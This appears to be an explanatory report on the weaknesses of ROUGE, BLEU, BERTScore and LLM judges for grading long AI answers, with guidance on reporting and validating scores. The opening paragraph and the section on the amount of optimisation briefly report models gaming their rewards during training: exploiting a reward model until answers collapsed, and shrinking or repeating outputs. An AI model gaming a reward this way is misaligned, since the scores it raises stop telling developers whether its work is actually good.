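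Judges and reward models still have weaknesses that training can exploit. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models and found that they remain poor at judging long texts, with accuracy depending partly on where in the text an error occurs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an early training run in which answers improved and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model. The developers penalized length to counter the reward model's bias toward long answers.

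### Why do the results differ?

#### The quality of the references

The best-supported explanation is that overlap with a reference is a useful reward only if the reference is worth imitating. Chang and colleagues tested this directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 difficult prompts with different references:

| References | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original mix of human and model answers | 45.3 |
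| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Training with Gemini's references barely improved on the untrained model's 34.3, even though Gemini was one of the strongest models. The reason may be their length, which averaged about 670 tokens across the 50,000 prompts, while the model could write only 512 during training. For a 512-token answer scored against a 670-token reference, the brevity penalty alone would cut the BLEU score by about a quarter. A good reference for BLEU therefore also has to be about as long as the answers the model can give.

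The other experiments used weaker references. Paulus and colleagues used highlights from news websites. Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave such highlights 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. Li and colleagues' references included Reddit replies and answers from an old OpenAI model. When they trained a model to imitate these references, its ratings fell sharply, which suggests that its own answers were already better than the references.

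The results also depended on the starting model. Chang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested BLEU mostly on models with no previous instruction training, which had a lot to learn from a good reference. Li and colleagues started with models that could already follow instructions. When Jiang and colleagues applied their own keyword-and-style reward to both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose by 28.2 points from 11.6 for the version without instruction training, but by only 5.4 points from 41.0 for the instruction-trained version. Chang and colleagues also found that Qwen models did worse if they had supervised training before reinforcement learning. BLEU's gains are probably smaller for instruction-trained models too, but Jiang and colleagues used BLEU only on the version of Qwen without instruction training.

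#### The choice of prompts

Training on many varied prompts may also make a crude score more useful. Answering the question, using the requested format and getting common facts right can raise the score on most prompts, while an accidental match with one reference doesn't help with thousands of others. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English, and BLEU scored the answer with both languages and the correct figure of 6.1 billion higher.

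The difficulty of the training prompts mattered. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 after BLEU training on the 1,000 hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on 1,000 random ones and 33.4 after training on the 1,000 easiest, slightly below the untrained model's score. The experiment didn't test variety separately, though, and variety can't prevent tricks that work on every prompt, such as adding common words.

#### The amount of optimisation

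Stiennon and colleagues increased the strength of selection until quality fell. Chang and colleagues trained for one pass through 5,000 prompts and write that they didn't fully explore longer training, so their results don't rule out a decline in quality with more training.

Other rewards show how such a decline can happen:

- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques resembling human ones. When the reward measured recall, it wrote too many critiques. After a switch to F1 and longer training, it repeated the same ones.
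- *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) selected answers by their word overlap with the instruction. On two of four benchmarks, the selected answers got worse as the number of candidates grew.
- *LIFT* (2026) trained a model with a reward that checked formal requirements but not whether the answer addressed the question. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 within 390 steps.

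None of these experiments used BLEU against a strong reference, so they don't show when training on BLEU would fail. Modern models are also already fluent before this training, so broken sentences like those Paulus and colleagues saw may take longer to appear.

#### Who judged the results

The early studies relied on outside raters, while most of the evidence for BLEU comes from an LLM judge and two co-authors. Judges may favour features that training happens to increase, such as lists and headings. The BLEU-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B used such formatting in 71% of its answers, compared with 48% after supervised training. The factuality results make it unlikely that style explains the whole improvement, but outside raters haven't confirmed how large the improvement is.

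## When are these scores still useful, and what should accompany them?

ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore are still useful for measuring how close one text is to another, comparing models on short factual questions and detecting when a system's output has changed. They don't reliably show whether a long answer is true, or which of two long answers is better. Readers need to know the settings used to compute a score and how well it agrees with human ratings of the same kind of answer.

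### What are the advantages?

The overlap scores take very little compute. The fast version of BLEU that Chang and colleagues tested took 0.0008 seconds per answer, so scoring a million answers would take about 13 minutes. An LLM judge needs a separate call to a large model for each answer.

These scores are also repeatable. The same texts, software and settings always give the same ROUGE score. An LLM judge's ratings can change between runs, and the company that runs the model may update or withdraw it. BERTScore also depends on a language model, but researchers can keep a copy of that model and the software needed to run it.

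Finally, anyone can check how an overlap score was calculated. A developer can list every matching word in Answer A of the ibuprofen example and see why it gets 0.889. An LLM judge can generate an explanation for its rating, but the explanation may not reflect how the model produced the rating.

None of this makes a score valid. Reiter (2022, *Why is ROUGE so popular*) knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in the real world.

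### Which uses does the evidence support?

#### Short factual answers

The scores agree best with people when a question has one factual answer, and better still when researchers compare models' averages. Even then, agreement isn't guaranteed. In *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, Junqueira and Moreira (2026) asked four models to answer, in one short sentence each, 50 Portuguese questions from a dataset about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change. The correlation with human ratings of correctness was 0.04 for ROUGE-L and 0.03 for BERTScore F1. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model that wrote fuller answers, received the highest human ratings but the lowest ROUGE-L and BERTScore F1 of the four.

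Most of the answers were good, with average correctness ratings between 4.46 and 4.74 out of 5, and the raters often disagreed, so almost any metric would have performed poorly. The scores are probably more useful for finding models that often get facts wrong than for ranking models that rarely do.

#### Closeness to a fixed text

Overlap scores are useful when an answer should match the reference word for word, as with a transcript, a quotation or a required legal notice, because they measure that match directly.

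These scores can also show how much of a draft is kept after editing. Reiter describes a system that writes summaries of medical consultations, which doctors correct before releasing them. Scoring each draft against its corrected version gives a rough measure of how much the doctors changed. It doesn't measure how serious the changes were, since a single corrected word could be a drug's name.

#### Detecting changes

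A developer can save a system's answers to a fixed set of questions and use them as references after a software update. Many systems vary their wording from run to run, so the developer first needs to compare two runs of the unchanged system. In an invented example, those two runs have an average ROUGE-L of 0.62 against each other, but the new version's answers average only 0.41 against the old ones. Over a few hundred questions, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and somebody should read a sample of the new answers to see whether they are better or worse.

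#### Pass marks and product testing

Fixed pass marks have much less support. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) cites earlier research that treats a BERTScore above 0.6, or a BLEU-4 or ROUGE-L above 0.4, as very good performance. But the paper calls the scores a weak proxy for quality and uses them only to choose between models. That caution is sensible, because even unrelated English sentences have a BERTScore of about 0.8 with the default model. In the ibuprofen example, only the dangerous answer scores above 0.4 on both BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L.

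*Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), on the developer Hamel Husain's website, says they aren't useful in most AI applications. It recommends studying a product's actual errors and writing a pass-or-fail test for each kind. For example, an assistant for estate agents might make two kinds of error that a similarity score would miss. It might suggest viewings that aren't available, which ordinary code can check against the calendar, or confuse one type of client with another, which an LLM judge can check.

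The same page makes exceptions for search, where similarity helps find relevant documents, and for measuring how varied a system's outputs are. In both cases the developer wants to measure similarity itself and doesn't need a reference answer.

### What should researchers report?

"ROUGE-1" and "BLEU" each name a family of calculations. Even preparing the text can change the result completely. Take the reference "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding." and the candidate "ibuprofen raised the risks of bleeding":

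| Preparation | Matching words | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text at spaces | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| Also ignore capitals and punctuation | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Also reduce words to their stems | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

The effect is smaller on a whole test set, but it can still exceed the gains that many papers report for a new method. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one translation system in 12 language directions, preparing the texts in several common ways. The BLEU scores for the same translations differed by about 1 point out of 100 on average and by 1.8 points for German to English. Ignoring capital letters raised one of the German-to-English scores by another 1.2 points.

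Two other choices had even larger effects. Adding a second reference raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both the translations and the references raised another score from 22.2 to 25.4, because two different rare words then count as a match.

Post also tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used, but the answer was unclear for four of them. One of those four was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

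*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers and found similar problems with ROUGE. Most of the papers left out details needed to reproduce their scores, and many used unofficial software with defects that produced incorrect scores.

#### SacreBLEU and settings codes

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that downloads the references for standard translation tests, splits all the text into tokens itself and prints a code recording its settings. The code is a string of short abbreviations. One example shows that the program:

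- distinguished capital letters (c.mixed)
- scored English-to-German translations (l.en-de) against one reference (#.1)
- used exponential smoothing (s.exp)
- used the WMT14 test set (t.wmt14) and the standard "13a" tokenisation (tok.13a)
- was version 1.2.10 of SacreBLEU.

The code only helps if people publish it. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) reviewed 769 papers and found that authors often left it out, and that some copied BLEU scores from earlier work without using SacreBLEU.

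BERTScore's settings code follows the same idea, and there is some evidence that it helps. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) repeated earlier experiments and got average correlations for BERTScore within about 0.005 of the published ones. For MoverScore, which has no such code, the difference was about 0.05. The code doesn't cover everything, though. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated spaces create extra tokens with the default model, so researchers should remove them before scoring.

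#### A reporting list

| Score | What to report |
|---|---|
| All | Software and version; treatment of capitals, punctuation and token boundaries; who wrote the references, how many there are per question and how the program combines them |
| ROUGE | Version (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L); recall or F1; whether the program reduces words to stems; sentence-level or summary-level ROUGE-L |
| BLEU | Longest n-gram; smoothing method; one score for the whole test set or an average over answers; SacreBLEU's code, if available |
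| BERTScore | Precision, recall or F1; language model and layer; idf weighting; rescaling; treatment of texts over the length limit; software library version |

A complete description of the scoring can fit in one sentence, such as "We computed sentence-level ROUGE-L F1 using rouge-score 0.1.2 with stemming, against one doctor-written reference per question."

Reporting the settings makes a score reproducible, but readers also need something to compare the score with, such as a random baseline. Krishnappa and colleagues also recommend reporting the lengths of the references and the ratio of answer length to reference length. The ratio is especially useful for long answers, because readers can use it to work out how high ROUGE F1 could have been.

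### How do the alternatives compare?

Each of the main alternatives replaces word matching with a judgement about meaning, and each has its own weaknesses:

| Method | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Whatever its instructions ask for, with or without a reference | May favour long answers or its own style; ratings change with the instructions and the model version |
| Implication model | Whether the answer implies the reference | Ignores false additions; has trouble with partly correct answers |
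| Point-by-point rubric | Which points of the reference the answer covers or contradicts | Misses errors that concern none of the points; usually relies on an LLM to do the checking |

#### Models that test for implication

A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates the probability that one text implies another. If an answer implies the reference, it contains the required information, regardless of its wording or how much else it includes.

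Balamurali and Cheng (2025) compared this approach with older scores and LLM judges in *Revisiting NLI*. Their dataset, DIVER-QA, has 3,000 answers by five models to 600 questions from five collections, which include trivia and medical exams. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority decided the label.

The researchers used an existing implication model and added a check for whether the reference appears word for word in the answer. They combined the two as follows:

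- z = w₁ × probability of implication + w₂ × exact match (1 or 0)
- probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

They set the weights w₁ and w₂ using 5,000 separate questions. An answer passes if its probability is above 0.5. The published formula seems to leave out a constant, because with positive weights z can't be negative, so no answer's probability would fall below 0.5.

In the results, the Matthews correlation is Pearson's coefficient for yes-or-no labels, so 0 means no relation:

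| Method | Agreement with people | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 56.2% | 0.00 |
| Implication model | 83.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| Implication model with exact match | 84.5% | 0.66 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 89.9%, for both GPT-4o and the combined method, but the results table doesn't support it.

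ROUGE-L's 28.6% agreement with people looks worse than guessing because of the pass mark. Balamurali and Cheng counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.5, but the answers were often full sentences and the references a word or two. For example, one reference is "yes", and a correct answer explaining that both men were American gets a ROUGE-L score of 0 because it doesn't contain that word. The published figures imply that about 73% of the answers were correct but fewer than 2% passed on ROUGE-L. Labelling every answer correct would have matched people's judgments about 73% of the time, more often than ROUGE-L, BERTScore or the Llama judge did.

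BERTScore's result is also doubtful, because BLEURT, a different score, had practically identical results overall and on every question collection. The researchers attribute this to using the same pass mark of 0.5, but two different scores are unlikely to put the same answers above it every time, so a copying error seems more plausible.

The comparison between the implication model and GPT-4o is more convincing. The two models performed about equally well, though the implication model is orders of magnitude smaller. *BERT-as-a-Judge* similarly proposes a small model as a cheaper way to compare answers with references. But a cheap LLM isn't always a good substitute. When the Llama judge had to reply with a single 1 or 0, its verdicts had no relation to the human labels.

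DIVER-QA mostly tests whether a long answer contains a short fact, which suits implication models. Balamurali and Cheng report that their method still has trouble with partly correct and multi-step answers. The method can also miss dangerous additions. The answer "You should not take ibuprofen with warfarin because it raises the risk of bleeding, so take aspirin instead" implies the ibuprofen reference, but aspirin can also cause bleeding.

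#### Point-by-point rubrics

A rubric gives partial credit. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, have a language model divide the reference into separate points and give each one a weight w of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). The model then compares the answer with each point. Coverage m is 1 if the answer fully covers the point, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 otherwise. Conflict p is 1 if the answer contradicts the point and 0 otherwise. This gives two scores:

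- coverage score = Σ(m × w) / Σw
- conflict score = Σ(p × w) / Σw

The ibuprofen reference could have two points: don't take the drugs together (weight 3), and the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 2). If the language model makes no mistakes, the scores are:

| Answer | Coverage | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong and dangerous) | 0 | 1 |
| B (correct paraphrase) | 1 | 0 |
| C (correct, with more detail) | 1 | 0 |
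| D (doesn't answer) | 0 | 0 |

This matches how sensible people would rank the answers. An answer that gave the advice without the reason would get 3/5 for coverage. The advice to take aspirin instead would not lower the score here either, because it contradicts neither point.

Yu and colleagues tested their rubric on ten tasks with long answers, such as summarising meetings and answering questions about contracts. The coverage score's Spearman correlation with a ranking of the answers was between 0.34 and 0.88, while ROUGE-L's was between −0.40 and 0.80. But GPT-4o produced that ranking, and a language model also produced the rubric scores. If the ranking and the scores share a bias, such as towards a certain style, the correlation rises even though the rubric is no closer to human judgement. The researchers also kept only answers that were far apart in the ranking, which makes the task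 easier for every method.

#### Biases of LLM judges

Xian and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with people much better than ROUGE-L and BERTScore did on the open-ended questions they tested, but that the judges also had several weaknesses.

The LLM judges were lenient towards long answers. On the two factual datasets, the lowest scores from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 rose considerably as answers got longer, and Claude 3.5's scores generally rose with length. The paper's introduction says that LLM judges show no significant length bias, but its detailed results and conclusion say that they do.

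The judge models also favoured their own answers. In one comparison, Gemini 2.0's answers had a win rate of 0.468 when Gemini was the judge and about 0.26 when the judge was GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. All three judges still ranked Claude 3.5 first. Xian and colleagues therefore recommend using several judges and trusting their rankings more than their scores.

GPT-4o also gave more high scores with a short prompt than with a longer one. More detailed instructions raised its correlation with human ratings on ASQA, the dataset of ambiguous questions, from 0.42 to 0.55, but none of the nine prompts in a further test worked best for every model's answers. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also changed some results. On WikiEval, GPT-4o's own answers ranked fourth at a temperature of 0, sixth at 0.3 and second at 0.7. The models' average scores there were so close that small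 changes reordered them. On ASQA, where the scores were further apart, the ranking stayed the same.

These judges are old, and some of their biases may have shrunk. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias towards longer answers of at most 0.010 in 21 judges, and agreement (kappa) rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found large differences between judges when it compared answers with expanded versions. On its scale, where 0 is neutral and positive numbers favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. The size of the bias seems to depend on how researchers test for it, and a developer can't assume that a new judge is free of it.

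Self-preference also varies. In Junqueira and Moreira's Portuguese test, GPT-4o didn't favour its own answers, but it scored every model too highly, with averages of at least 4.94 out of 5 for correctness. It gave full marks to an answer that wrongly claimed the text didn't say where an oil well was.

Length affects LLM judges in the opposite way to ROUGE-L and BERTScore, so Xian and colleagues suggest combining the judges with one of these scores to balance the effect. This could help with factual questions. It would mostly add noise on open-ended questions, because the two scores had almost no relation to quality there.

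#### Judging without a reference

Many questions have no reference answer, so a judge has to compare two answers directly. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million pairs of long answers, each labelled with the answer people preferred. On a test sample, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer 69.4% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.3%.

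A simple statistical model did just as well, at 68.3%. It used the differences between the two answers' ratings on nine qualities. Coherence and completeness mattered most, and factuality mattered very little. However, language models supplied several of the ratings, so this method isn't independent of LLM judges.

The low weight for factuality may partly reflect the source of the preferences, many of which come from SHP-2, an existing dataset based on votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. According to Jahan and colleagues, it rests mainly on the assumption that people preferred a later comment if it had a higher score than an earlier one. Voters may not check facts, and they may reward jokes or good timing. Relying on votes also limits how closely any judge could match the labels.

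The judges made several kinds of inconsistent choices:

- **Circular preferences:** a judge sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened in 4.7% of the cases tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini.
- **Order:** swapping the two answers lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama 4, but hardly affected GPT-4o.
- **Length:** when GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times.
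- **Typing errors:** small spelling changes in the answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about a tenth, while synonyms lowered it by less than 3%.

A developer can reduce the effect of answer order by running each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and counting a changed verdict as a tie.

### A check that anyone can run

A published correlation may not apply to a different product, so the safest approach is to test a score on the answers it will actually grade:

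1. Draw about 100 answers at random and have three people rate each one from 1 to 5 without seeing its score. At three minutes per rating, this takes 15 hours of work in total.
2. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the score and the average rating, answer by answer. If the answers come from several models, do this separately for each model.
3. Copy every answer with an average rating of 4 or more and change one important fact in the copy, such as a number, a name or a "not".
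4. Score the false copies and count how often a false copy scores at least as high as the true original.
5. Where possible, also compare each false copy with a different correct answer to the same question.

This example uses eight answers and invented numbers, with ROUGE-L as the score:

| Answer | Human rating | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L of the false copy | ROUGE-L of another correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
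| 1 | 5.0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.38 | – | – |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0.30 | – | – |
| 7 | 1.7 | 0.26 | – | – |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.33 | – | – |

For the correlation, rank the answers from best to worst by rating and again by ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-L ranks of answers 1 to 8 are 7, 1, 8, 3, 2, 5, 6 and 4. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 90, so for n = 8 answers:

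Spearman's coefficient = 1 − 6 × 90 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 540/504 = −0.07

Across these eight answers, the score has practically no relation to the ratings, but eight are far too few to be sure. Even with 100 answers, a correlation coefficient within about 0.2 of zero could be chance.

In the false-copy test, only answer 2 scores higher than its false copy. Answers 1 and 4 tie with theirs, which happens when neither the original word nor its replacement matches anything in the reference. Answer 3 scores lower than its false copy, which can easily happen when the change removes a "not". Against the reference "avoid combining ibuprofen with warfarin", the correct answer "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 6/11, or 0.545. Without "not", the score rises to 6/10, or 0.6, because "not" didn't match anything in the reference.

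The last column is a harder test because the false copy's wording may be closer to the reference than the other correct answer's is. The false copy scores higher in three of the four cases (answers 1, 2 and 4). A developer with these results shouldn't use ROUGE-L to choose between answers, even if a larger sample produced a better correlation.

The same check works for an LLM judge, an implication model or a rubric, and is worth repeating whenever the judge, its instructions or the kind of question changes.
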